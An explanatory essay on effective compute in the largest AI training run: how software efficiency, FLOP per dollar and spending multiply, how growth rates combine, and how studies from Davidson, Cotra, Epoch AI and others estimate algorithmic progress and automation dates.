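# Effective compute in the largest training run: how software, FLOP per dollar and spending multiply, and how the product sets what AI can automate

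## What effective compute is and why it is used to date automation

Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train an AI system, adjusted for how well the algorithms of the time use it. Some forecasters treat it as the main measure of AI progress. They project the effective compute of the largest training run in each future year, estimate how much a system would need to do a given share of human work, and find the year when the first figure exceeds the second. The approach draws on evidence that simple formulas based on training computation closely predict the performance of AI systems, according to research cited in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research organisation Epoch AI.

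### FLOP, training and running

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Today's AI systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, a developer feeds the network data, and the computer repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to improve the outputs. Nearly all of this work is arithmetic, so the number of FLOP is a fair measure of a training run's size.

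GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at an early forecast of this kind. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The benchmark chip in *GATE*, Nvidia's H100, costs roughly $30,000 and can perform about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. At full capacity, one H100 would need more than three years for GPT-3's training run and more than 3,000 years for Grok-3's, which is why developers connect thousands of chips.

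FLOP measures the total number of operations in a job, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures how fast a machine performs them. People often confuse the two, so it helps to check which one a number describes. *GATE*, for example, expands FLOP in a footnote as "floating point operations per second", even though it measures training runs in total operations.

Once training ends, the developer has a fixed set of parameters. Running the model also takes computation, known as inference or runtime compute. Training is a fixed cost, paid before the model does anything useful, while runtime compute is a recurring cost, because every email the model drafts or program it writes uses more. The parameters are a file, so the developer can copy them onto as many machines as it can afford without training the model again.

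### Why this year's run can achieve more than last year's

The first of three reasons is better algorithms. Researchers keep finding network designs and training methods that reach the same performance with fewer FLOP. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* points to several from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, such as training a model to predict multiple pieces of text at once. It says new techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year.

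The second factor is cheaper hardware. As chips improve, a dollar buys more FLOP. The third is a bigger budget. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. These company totals include the cost of running models for customers, so they overstate the cost of any one training run, but they do show how fast spending has grown.

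A training run's physical compute is the number of FLOP it performs, which depends on hardware and budget. Algorithms determine how much each FLOP accomplishes. The three factors multiply, so modest gains in each can produce a large gain in effective compute.

### The unit

Forecasters use effective compute to put better algorithms and more FLOP on one scale. It is the number of FLOP that the algorithms of a base year would have needed to get the same result. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses 2020 as the base year and defines effective compute as software times physical compute. "Software" here means software efficiency, the number of FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms to match one FLOP with today's.

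In his example, one FLOP in 2025 does the work of ten in 2020. On that assumption, a 2025 training run of 10²⁶ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁷ "2020-FLOP". A team using 2020 algorithms would need ten times as many operations to train an equally capable system.

Davidson's factor of ten is an illustration, not a measurement. Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which reworks Davidson's model with newer data, puts algorithmic improvement at about a factor of ten between 2022 and 2024 alone. The gap between the two figures matters a great deal for forecasts, and it shows why effective compute figures must be given with their base year. If algorithms did improve tenfold from 2022 to 2024, then 10²⁷ FLOP in 2022 units and 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 units describe the same run. Anyone who compares a requirement in 2020-FLOP with the physical FLOP of a current run will think AI is further from meeting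 it than the model implies.

### Why the largest run matters

These models track the largest single training run rather than the world's total training compute, because a developer only has to train an AI system once. Suppose a thousand laboratories use the same algorithms and each trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. Together they have used 10²⁷ FLOP, but the best system that anyone can copy is still a 10²⁴-FLOP system. If one laboratory had used all 10²⁷ FLOP in a single run, everyone with access to the result could be using a much more capable model. The largest run therefore indicates how capable the best available system is at a given date.

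The "largest" training run is the one with the most effective compute, so a run with half the FLOP of another but algorithms three times as efficient is larger.

Users can partly make up for a smaller training run by using more compute at runtime, for instance by letting a model reason for longer or by generating many answers and keeping the best. *GATE* assumes that one to two orders of magnitude of extra runtime compute (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten) can replace about one order of magnitude of training compute. This substitution stops working after a few orders of magnitude at most, and past that point only a larger training run will make a harder task possible. The world's total stock of chips still matters because it limits how many copies of the best model can work at once.

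### What share of tasks AI can do

The comparison also needs a measure of how much human work AI can do, and Davidson uses the share of cognitive tasks it can perform. His full *Takeoff speeds report* defines a cognitive task as any part of a workflow that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This covers nearly all office work and a good deal of manual work. In a plumber's job, looking at the leak, choosing a plan and deciding second by second what to do with the wrench all count as cognitive tasks, although physically turning the wrench does not.

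Tasks differ in importance, so each gets a weight equal to what people earned doing it in 2020 divided by everything people earned that year. In a toy economy, two people each work 40 hours a week. An accountant on $40 an hour spends 10 hours checking invoices, and a clerk on $20 an hour spends 20. Each earns $400 for that task, or $800 out of a total payroll of $2,400, so checking invoices is a third of the work by value, although it takes 37.5% of the hours. Davidson puts world output at about $100 trillion a year, with roughly half going to labour. On those figures, AI that took over 20% of cognitive tasks would do work worth about $10 trillion a year, which he concedes is a bit high because many tasks have a physical component.

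The measure has obvious weaknesses. Nobody has a list of all the tasks in the economy, and Davidson accepts that the percentage will be hard to measure in practice. The 2020 weights also stay fixed as the economy changes, so the measure misses new kinds of work, and it gives unpaid work no weight. But it provides a single number that fits into standard economic models of automation.

In this literature, AI can *readily perform* a task if it is capable of doing it, adapting the work to use AI would be profitable, and organisations could finish adapting within a year of making it a priority. AI can *readily automate* the task if there is also enough runtime compute to replace everyone who does it now.

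The *Takeoff speeds report* imagines an AI that can perform half of all cognitive tasks in a world with only enough computing power to run one copy. That AI could readily perform 50% of tasks but readily automate essentially none of them, because automating a task also requires doing enough of it. If people write a billion emails a day, AI systems have to be able to write more than a billion of similar quality. The largest training run therefore determines what AI can readily perform, while what it can readily automate also depends on the supply of chips.

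Neither phrase means that anyone has handed the work to AI. A law may forbid it, or firms may be slow to do it. Davidson's model leaves out the lag between developing a system and deploying it, so its dates mark when automation becomes practical, which will be before the effects appear in employment figures.

### From Bio Anchors to GATE

The idea that AI would match people once computers became powerful enough is old, and *GATE* cites a 1976 paper by the roboticist Hans Moravec as a forerunner. The current line of models begins with *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), by Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when somebody would be able to afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Her report, usually called Bio Anchors, estimated the computation required by comparison with the processing power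 of the human brain, the learning a person does in a lifetime, the information in the genome, and the whole course of evolution. These comparisons gave her a very wide probability distribution for the FLOP that training would have needed with 2020 methods. She then projected algorithmic efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending forward to see when their product would reach the required amount.

Bio Anchors has one threshold, and before AI crosses it, AI has no effect on how quickly the three factors grow. Davidson wanted to estimate the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, so he needed a range of lower thresholds as well. If AI can do a fifth of cognitive work, some of that work will be research on algorithms and chips. In his simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, which Epoch AI coded, partial automation therefore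 speeds up all three factors, and spending rises because the economy grows. The model keeps Cotra's distribution for the final requirement but reaches it sooner, with a median year of 2043, compared with 2053 for Bio Anchors. Davidson attributes the difference to this feedback, a higher ceiling on spending, and the possibility that a very large amount of runtime compute could make full automation happen earlier.

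Investment in Davidson's model follows growth rates that the user sets, while in *GATE* an imaginary planner chooses it. The planner divides the economy's resources between consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital, and splits the available computing power between training and running AI, so as to maximise the value of consumption over the long run. If the planner expects large returns from automation, it spends heavily now. Epoch AI used a planner to avoid guessing how the markets for chips and AI will be organised. This is a reasonable simplification, but it means that *GATE*'s spending path shows what would be worthwhile under the model's assumptions, and real companies might invest much less, or more. *GATE*'s automation percentages are also not interchangeable with Davidson's, because they are shares of all labour tasks, including manual ones.

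Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra for the structure of her forecast and attributes its main error to one input, the speed of algorithmic progress, which she set far too low. The post calls her central date about twenty years too late, but this is relative to newer forecasts, since nobody yet knows the true date.

### The assumption underneath

Davidson's version of this approach assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the ideas and algorithms of 2020, and that progress in algorithms since then has only reduced that amount. He defines AGI as AI that can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks.

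The claim is weaker than it may sound, because the amount of compute could be vastly more than anyone could buy, and 2020 code need not have worked unchanged. Davidson imagines giving the experts of 2020 two to five years to experiment with their new supply of compute and design the training run.

Using effective compute to date automation still assumes something substantial, that an amount of computation can measure the whole distance between the AI of 2020 and AGI. Every discovery is treated as a reduction in the FLOP required. If AGI instead needs an idea that no amount of computation could replace, a modern FLOP has no equivalent in 2020 FLOP, and the calculation cannot start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, criticised Bio Anchors partly on these grounds. He expected a shift in methods that would not count as algorithmic progress, much as engineers could build an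 aeroplane in 1920 but not in 1900. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such shift had arrived by 2026 and that improvements could still be measured as a multiple of compute. That is decent evidence that the measure has worked so far, but weaker evidence that it will work all the way to AGI.

A milder problem arises even if the assumption is true. *GATE* acknowledges that a single figure for software efficiency cannot capture improvements that save more compute at one scale than at another. If a new training method cuts the compute needed by a factor of two in a small run and by a factor of twenty in a huge one, then "one FLOP today is worth ten in 2020" is correct only for runs of a particular size.

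## Multiplying software, FLOP per dollar and spending

The effective compute of a training run is the product of three factors:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

The equation follows from the definitions, so the disagreements are about its inputs. Mistakes with units or percentages are easy to make, and either kind can move a forecast by years.

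### The units

Software efficiency is measured in 2020-FLOP per FLOP, hardware efficiency in FLOP per dollar, and spending in dollars. Their product is in 2020-FLOP, because the dollars and the FLOP cancel.

An H100 costs $30,000 and performs 3 × 10²² FLOP a year at full capacity. The *Takeoff speeds report* assumes in its hardware data that a chip is useful for two years, so an H100 would perform 6 × 10²² FLOP in its life, or 2 × 10¹⁸ for each dollar of its price. If we ignore power and networking, $100 million buys 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each of those does the work of ten 2020-FLOP, the run's effective compute is 2 × 10²⁷ 2020-FLOP.

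That calculation includes only the cost of the part of the chips' life that the run uses. If the run lasts four months, it needs 20,000 H100s, which cost $600 million to buy, but it uses only a sixth of their two-year life, so the run costs $100 million. In a projection of future models' training compute, Epoch AI instead counts spending as the full purchase cost of the cluster's hardware. That definition is valid, but multiplying $600 million by 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar gives an answer six times too large.

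If spending is measured as the purchase cost of the hardware, hardware efficiency has to be in FLOP per year per dollar, the unit *GATE* uses, and the length of the run becomes a fourth factor. In the example, $600 million × 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar × one third of a year again gives 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Why growth rates add

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In powers of ten, the effective compute of the $100 million run is 8 (dollars) plus 18.3 (FLOP per dollar) plus 1 (software), or 27.3. A tenfold rise in any of the three factors adds 1 to this total.

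Growth rates add for the same reason, but only if they are the right kind of growth rate. Suppose all three factors rise by 10% in a year. Effective compute rises by a factor of 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331, so by 33.1% and not 30%. The extra 3.1 points are there because each factor's growth also applies to the growth in the other two. Over shorter intervals the extra shrinks faster than the growth itself: if each factor rises by 0.1%, the product rises by 0.3003%. Measured at an instant, the extra disappears and the rates add exactly. With g for the instantaneous growth rate,

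g(effective compute) = g(software efficiency) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

A quantity with an instantaneous rate g compounds continuously, so it grows by a factor of e^g in a year, where e is about 2.718. A yearly percentage compounds once a year. The two rates are close below about 10%, but the gap widens quickly above that. Davidson uses instantaneous rates throughout, and says so in a footnote.

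Three formulas convert an instantaneous rate (written as a decimal, so 0.4 for 40%) into the other units found in this literature:

- growth factor over one year = e^g
- doubling time in years = 0.693 ÷ g
- orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year = g ÷ 2.303

| Instantaneous rate | Growth factor over one year | Doubling time | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 1.25 | 3.2 years | 0.10 |
| 28% | 1.32 | 2.5 years | 0.12 |
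| 40% | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 0.17 |
| 72% | 2.05 | 0.96 years | 0.31 |
| 110% | 3.00 | 0.63 years | 0.48 |
| 230% | 10.0 | 0.30 years | 1.00 |

Doubling times and OOMs per year are safer to quote than percentages, because each has only one meaning. OOMs per year can also be added across factors, unlike doubling times. If all three factors have the same doubling time, their product doubles three times as fast. In Bio Anchors' best guess, spending, FLOP per dollar and software efficiency each initially double about every two and a half years, so effective compute doubles about every ten months.

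### A worked example

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example that shows how to do the calculation and how it can go wrong. In the example, a weaker AI needs 10³⁰ 2020-FLOP to train, and AGI needs 10³⁶. Spending grows at 30%, FLOP per dollar at 40% and software efficiency at 40%. The goal is to calculate how long it takes to get from the first system to the second.

The rates add up to 110%. Dividing 1.1 by 2.303 gives 0.48 OOMs a year, and 6 OOMs at that speed take 12.6 years.

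By then, spending has risen about 43-fold, and FLOP per dollar and software efficiency have each risen about 152-fold, for a combined increase of a million-fold. A developer that began with a $100 million run would be spending $4.3 billion on the last one. If that figure looked absurd, the 30% would be wrong, even though the arithmetic works.

The usual mistake is to read 30%, 40% and 40% as yearly percentages. Effective compute would then grow by a factor of 1.3 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 2.55 a year, or 0.41 OOMs, and the same 6 OOMs would take 14.8 years. That is more than two years longer than the correct reading gives under the same assumptions.

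A worse mistake is to add the rates and then treat the 110% total as yearly growth. This makes effective compute appear to grow by a factor of only 2.1 a year, which gives an answer of 18.6 years. The correct way to combine yearly percentages is to multiply the yearly factors, or to convert each percentage to an instantaneous rate before adding. For example, a yearly rise of 40% is an instantaneous rate of 34%.

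### The simple model without automation

The 30% for spending in that example is a single constant rate. Davidson's own estimate splits it in two:

dollars spent on the largest run = world spending on compute × fraction of the world's compute in the largest run

The split is useful because the two parts face different limits. He treats growth in world spending as limited by how fast the industry can make chips. The fraction can rise much faster, since a developer only needs to get chips that already exist or that factories would have made anyway, but it must eventually stop rising. He thinks a realistic maximum is about 10% of a year's world compute, for example 30% of the chips for four months.

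He applies the split to the effective FLOP gap, the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AGI and the amount needed to train AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks. His best guess for the gap is 4 OOMs. He uses a simple model to estimate how long effective compute in the largest training run would take to cross the gap if AI did nothing to speed up research or the economy. He describes this as roughly how fast takeoff would be if developers only ever used their AIs for demos.

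The growth rates apply after what he calls "wake up", when governments, investors and large companies recognise how much advanced AI could earn. The *Takeoff speeds report* guesses that world spending on compute then grows at 22% a year, the fraction of it going to the largest training run at 75%, and software efficiency at 31%. FLOP per dollar initially grows at about 23% a year, doubling every three years. These rates add up to 151%, or 0.66 OOMs a year, close to the 0.7 he gives for the first phase.

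Once the fraction reaches its limit, it no longer contributes its 75%. The other three rates add up to 76%, which is 0.33 OOMs a year, but he gives about 0.4. The difference probably comes from hardware, because he expects progress in FLOP per dollar to speed up gradually as research spending accumulates. For the total to reach 0.4, FLOP per dollar would have to grow at about 39% a year.

For a gap of 4 OOMs, he assumes that the rising fraction supplies one. The other factors supply the remaining three at 0.4 OOMs a year, which takes 7.5 years, and he rounds this to 8. If the gap is only 2 OOMs, the rising fraction can supply half of it, and crossing it takes 2 to 3 years. Halving the gap cuts the time by well over half because the fast phase covers a much larger share of the smaller gap.

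How much the fraction can still rise also matters a lot. If it could rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold, crossing the 4-OOM gap would take about five and a half years at his rates.

With the growth rates in Bio Anchors, the 4 OOMs would take 11 years, or 15 if we include its slowdown in spending. Davidson's estimate of 8 years is not firm, because takeoff lasts about 12 years when the Full Takeoff Model simulates the same investment with some additional bottlenecks and still no automation.

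### Three times a year, or 72%?

According to Davidson's summary, the fraction will increase "by ~3X per year (growth rate of 72%)", but these two figures are inconsistent. Tripling each year requires an instantaneous growth rate of 110%, while a rate of 72% gives roughly a doubling. If the 72% is instead a yearly percentage increase, the fraction grows by a factor of only 1.72 each year.

The *Takeoff speeds report* contains both versions. Its discussion of the fraction uses one OOM every two years or so and correctly converts this to about 110%, which is the tripling. Where it adds up the growth of spending, it uses 75%. The simple model's results come from the slower figure, because 0.7 OOMs a year fits 75%, whereas a true tripling would give about 0.8. A footnote in the summary also gives three years for each OOM of the fraction, which again fits 72% or 75%.

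The choice makes little difference here. With one OOM of room, the 4-OOM gap takes 7.5 years at either rate, because the fraction reaches its limit long before the other factors close the rest of the gap. The 2-OOM gap takes about 2.7 years at the slower rate and 2.5 at the faster. The difference grows with more room, but is still only about half a year for a 4-OOM gap with 2 OOMs of room. The summary also uses "3X per year" when describing the full simulation, so anyone who wants to rerun that model should look up the parameter instead of relying on the prose.

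### Counting a gain twice

The three-factor equation is only as good as the boundaries between its factors. Some improvements could reasonably go under more than one heading, and a forecaster who takes each growth rate from a different source may include them twice. It helps to write physical compute out in full:

physical compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × length of the run in seconds

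Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so utilisation is always below 100%. If engineers raise it from 30% to 45%, the same cluster performs 50% more FLOP in the same time. A count of the FLOP performed already includes this gain. An estimate of software efficiency also includes it if the estimate is based on the falling cost of training a model to a given standard.

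The size of this error depends on how much utilisation has changed. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on an online forum, disputes an estimate that system optimisations had contributed up to a factor of 20 to progress. It says that the utilisation of large training runs varied by less than a factor of two over six years, because most of the engineering went into offsetting the growing burden of communication between chips as clusters expanded. A forum comment is not strong evidence, but if this one is right, counting utilisation twice would add at most 0.3 OOMs over the six years, or 0.05 a year, compared with 1.3 OOMs over the same period if the factor were 20.

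Number formats cause a similar problem. Chips can do more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits, so a developer that learns to train with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers gets more operations from the same hardware. If the hardware series uses each chip's speed in its fastest format, FLOP per dollar already includes this gain, and it shouldn't be counted in software efficiency too. The simplest fix is to use one format throughout the hardware series and count the gain from switching formats as software efficiency.

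A forecast can count longer training runs twice or leave them out, depending on how it defines spending. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumes that training runs could last between two and nine months, and notes a trend towards longer ones. Extending a run from two months to nine on the same cluster yields 4.5 times as many FLOP, or 0.65 OOMs. If spending means the cost of the chip time used, it already includes this gain, and adding a separate term for the run's length would count it twice. If spending means the purchase price of the cluster, the gain is left out unless the forecaster adds that term. Developers can't repeat this gain for long, because a run that takes several years would be out of date before it finished.

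If a shortage raises chip prices by 50%, a developer that buys the same number of chips spends 50% more and gets a third less FLOP per dollar, so the product of the two doesn't change. But a forecaster who takes spending from company accounts and FLOP per dollar from a trend that ignores the shortage will overestimate the developer's compute by 50%. Davidson avoids this error by, in effect, treating world spending as the number of chips and FLOP per dollar as FLOP per chip.

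### Better software improves old chips, better hardware does not

In the equation, doubling software efficiency has the same effect as doubling FLOP per dollar. But a developer that already owns many chips can benefit sooner from better software, because a new algorithm can run on all of those chips as soon as it is ready, while a better chip design helps only as the developer buys new chips.

*GATE* includes this asymmetry in its model of the world's stock of effective compute, which changes in three ways each year. The whole stock grows at the rate of software progress. It shrinks by about 30% as chips fail or become obsolete. New purchases add to it in proportion to the hardware and software efficiency at the time, and hardware progress affects the stock only through these purchases.

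A stock of 100 units of effective compute that loses 30% a year and gains 30 units a year from new chips stays level. If software efficiency doubles, the stock immediately becomes 200. If FLOP per dollar doubles instead, the same budget buys 60 units a year rather than 30. The stock is then 130 after one year, 151 after two and 183 after five, and gradually approaches 200.

In *GATE*, even a new algorithm makes only future training more productive. Compute already spent on the largest training run keeps the value it had when the developer spent it.

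When hardware improves at a steady rate, the three-factor equation works well enough despite the delay. The average chip in use is always behind the newest by about the same factor, which lowers the level of effective compute but not its growth rate. If hardware progress speeds up, as Davidson expects it to after wake up, the gap between the newest chips and the average widens. A forecast based on the newest chips' FLOP per dollar will then overstate the compute of a developer that still trains mostly on older ones.

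## Estimating software efficiency

Researchers infer software efficiency because they can't measure it directly from a training run. They estimate how many FLOP the run took and how capable the resulting model is, then attribute to software any improvement that the extra FLOP don't explain. Economists measure productivity growth in much the same way, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain.

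The calculation needs each model's training compute, capability and release date. Good data on compute and capability are rare, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out in a review of published estimates. Developers often keep their compute secret, and models soon reach top marks on most benchmarks (standard tests of AI), so few benchmarks can track progress for long. Published rates of software efficiency growth range from about 2 to 60 times a year. Over five years, a rate of 3 makes each FLOP 243 times as effective, a rate of 6 nearly 8,000 times, and a rate of 60 almost 800 million times.

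### Adding the calendar to a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and its training data. For language models, performance usually means loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. A standard version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to data.

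Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, let parameters and text gain value over time. They replaced N and D with effective quantities:

- effective N = N × e^(p × years since the base year)
- effective D = D × e^(q × years since the base year)

They then fitted p and q to the results of many models. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the FLOP needed for a fixed loss fall at the rate p + q. If p and q were both 0.52, a developer could get the same performance each year with 41% fewer parameters and 41% less text than the year before, which would take 65% fewer FLOP.

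In more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, and is the source of the often-quoted "three times a year". The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

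The estimate is weak because compute and calendar date rose together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The fit also assumes that every laboratory has the same software quality at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Epoch AI's review, written by someone who also worked on the 2024 paper, calls his argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

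Laboratories seem to differ greatly in software efficiency. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), the compute that developers need for the same capability differs by up to 61-fold. Improvements that all developers shared raised efficiency only 7.5-fold in total, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. If compute grew four- to fivefold a year, this growth took between five and six years, and shared improvements raised efficiency only about 1.4-fold a year.

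### Following the compute needed for one score

A simpler method is to pick a benchmark score and track, year by year, the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They rebuilt 15 open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months.

The estimated contribution of better algorithms depends on the score that models are required to reach. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that algorithms seem to contribute little when the target is easy, because even early models soon reach it with more compute. If the target is hard, an early model might have needed an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach it, so algorithms appear to account for nearly all the progress.

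The highest recent estimate of software progress comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, he fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction in compute per year. A weighted average, with weights he chose himself, was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

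The individual slopes vary enormously. The saving was 2.1-fold a year at a score of 50, based on just two models, and about 30,000-fold at 45, based on six models released within seven months. The first of those six was Grok-3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute, by the available estimates. Algorithms did not improve that much in a week. Dropping Grok-3 still leaves a slope of more than 3,000-fold, so that outlier only partly explains the steep slope.

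Selecting the model that used the least compute at each date also makes the method sensitive to errors, because a model may be selected only because someone underestimated its compute. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200-fold a year, largely because of wrong compute figures for a couple of models. His overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, which is more cautious than his headline figure.

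He also checked one pair of models by hand. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that software efficiency grew about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, so it uses more compute at runtime, which offsets part of the saving in training.

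DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored about 66 on the index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³, a twentieth as much. A critic in the comments thought the method unreliable but still predicted 3 × 10²³, about a thirteenth. Anyone checking these forecasts should use the same version of the index, because its mix of benchmarks changes.

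### Putting benchmarks on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks to track progress for longer than any one of them stays useful. It assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. Because many models had taken several of the same benchmarks, 1,324 scores were enough to place 179 models on one scale.

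They then related capability to training FLOP, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the software. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but not in algorithms or data. The estimate uses three such families, each a generation of Meta's Llama with four models, and their average k is 0.168. With k fixed, each model's b follows from its capability and its compute. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

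The range was 1 to 50, mostly because k is so uncertain. With the same rise in b, a k of 0.20 would give 4.4 times a year and a k of 0.12 would give 12. A low k also raises b's growth, because compute then accounts for less of the improvement in the calculation. Llama 3.1, which had the lowest k, gave about 20 times a year, compared with 4 or 5 for the two older families. Ho and colleagues could not explain why.

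Other choices change the result less than one might expect from the range. Tracking the models with the best software instead of the most capable models raises the central estimate to 9. Including distilled models, which learn partly from a stronger model's outputs, lowers it to 5. When the same team simply tracked the compute needed for a given capability, as Scher did, they got about 10, but with results from 2 to 400.

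### Retraining models with parts removed

These designs all compare existing models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead uses ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a model, retrain it, and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. The paper does this for several innovations, including new ways to encode word order, keep numbers in a workable range and update the parameters.

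Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it 7.9-fold, including the gain from switching from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, which is too high because some innovations partly solve the same problem. A forecaster who combines the individual improvements that developers announce is likely to overestimate the total gain for the same reason.

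Three changes they did not test might add more. Published estimates are a factor of 2 for networks that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Including these would bring the total to about 76-fold. The 2024 time-trend study implies 22,000-fold over roughly the same period, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

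### Why one multiplier may not fit every scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether scale explained the missing gains. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of increasing size and measured how quickly loss fell as compute grew. The part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so each tenfold increase in compute helps the Transformer more. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Removing the improvements made to Transformers since 2017 barely changed the exponent, so those improvements seem to save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

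A second gain that grows with scale came from splitting the compute budget better. In 2020 the standard advice was to spend most extra compute on more parameters. Later work, known as Chinchilla, showed that developers should increase parameters and training text equally, so following the old advice does more harm as the budget grows.

To see how this affects a forecast, suppose a new training method appears in 2020. In a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, it achieves the same result as the old method would with twice as many FLOP, and this multiplier doubles with every tenfold increase in the run's training compute.

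| Physical compute | Multiplier | Effective compute, in old-method FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2 | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| 10²² FLOP | 8 | 8 × 10²² |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 128 | 1.28 × 10²⁸ |

A university that tests the method at 10²⁰ FLOP correctly reports a twofold gain, while a company that trains at 10²⁶ FLOP gets a 128-fold gain. If the company's runs grow tenfold every two years and nobody invents anything else, its multiplier doubles every two years. Anyone who fits a trend will then report software progress of 41% a year, although software has not changed since 2020. If the company later stops enlarging its runs, the multiplier stops growing, and a forecaster who extrapolated the 41% growth for another ten years would overstate effective compute by a factor of 32.

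The real estimates show the same pattern. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total efficiency gain since 2012 is about 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP and 3,360-fold for one of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 compute budget. On average, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.3. The 3,360-fold gain averages 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

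The estimated growth rate also depends on the baseline. A series of growing Transformers, all with the same modern design, appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs. The same series is always twice as efficient as older, ordinary Transformers, so its growth rate against that baseline is zero.

The reliability of this total depends on the extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and reaching 2023 budgets meant extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two powers were up to 25% larger or smaller, and the curves still matched the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be between 485 and 35,860, and the scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it.

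Epoch AI's review calls the study the most direct evidence for scale dependence, but not conclusive. It objects to the extrapolation and points out that models became more capable over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain more easily than scale dependence can. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, accepts the result more fully, saying that the study shows "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong. It sketches an extreme alternative in which better algorithms stop improving capability once there is too little training compute to exploit them. But it adds that developers with a fixed supply of compute might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

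That is a good reason not to assume that software progress would stop if compute growth stopped. But a method that works best in huge runs may look unimpressive in a small test, so a shortage of compute could prevent developers from discovering it. The evidence for the LSTM and the Transformer is strong within the range of the experiments. There is very little evidence either way for progress since 2023, much of which came from post-training and data.

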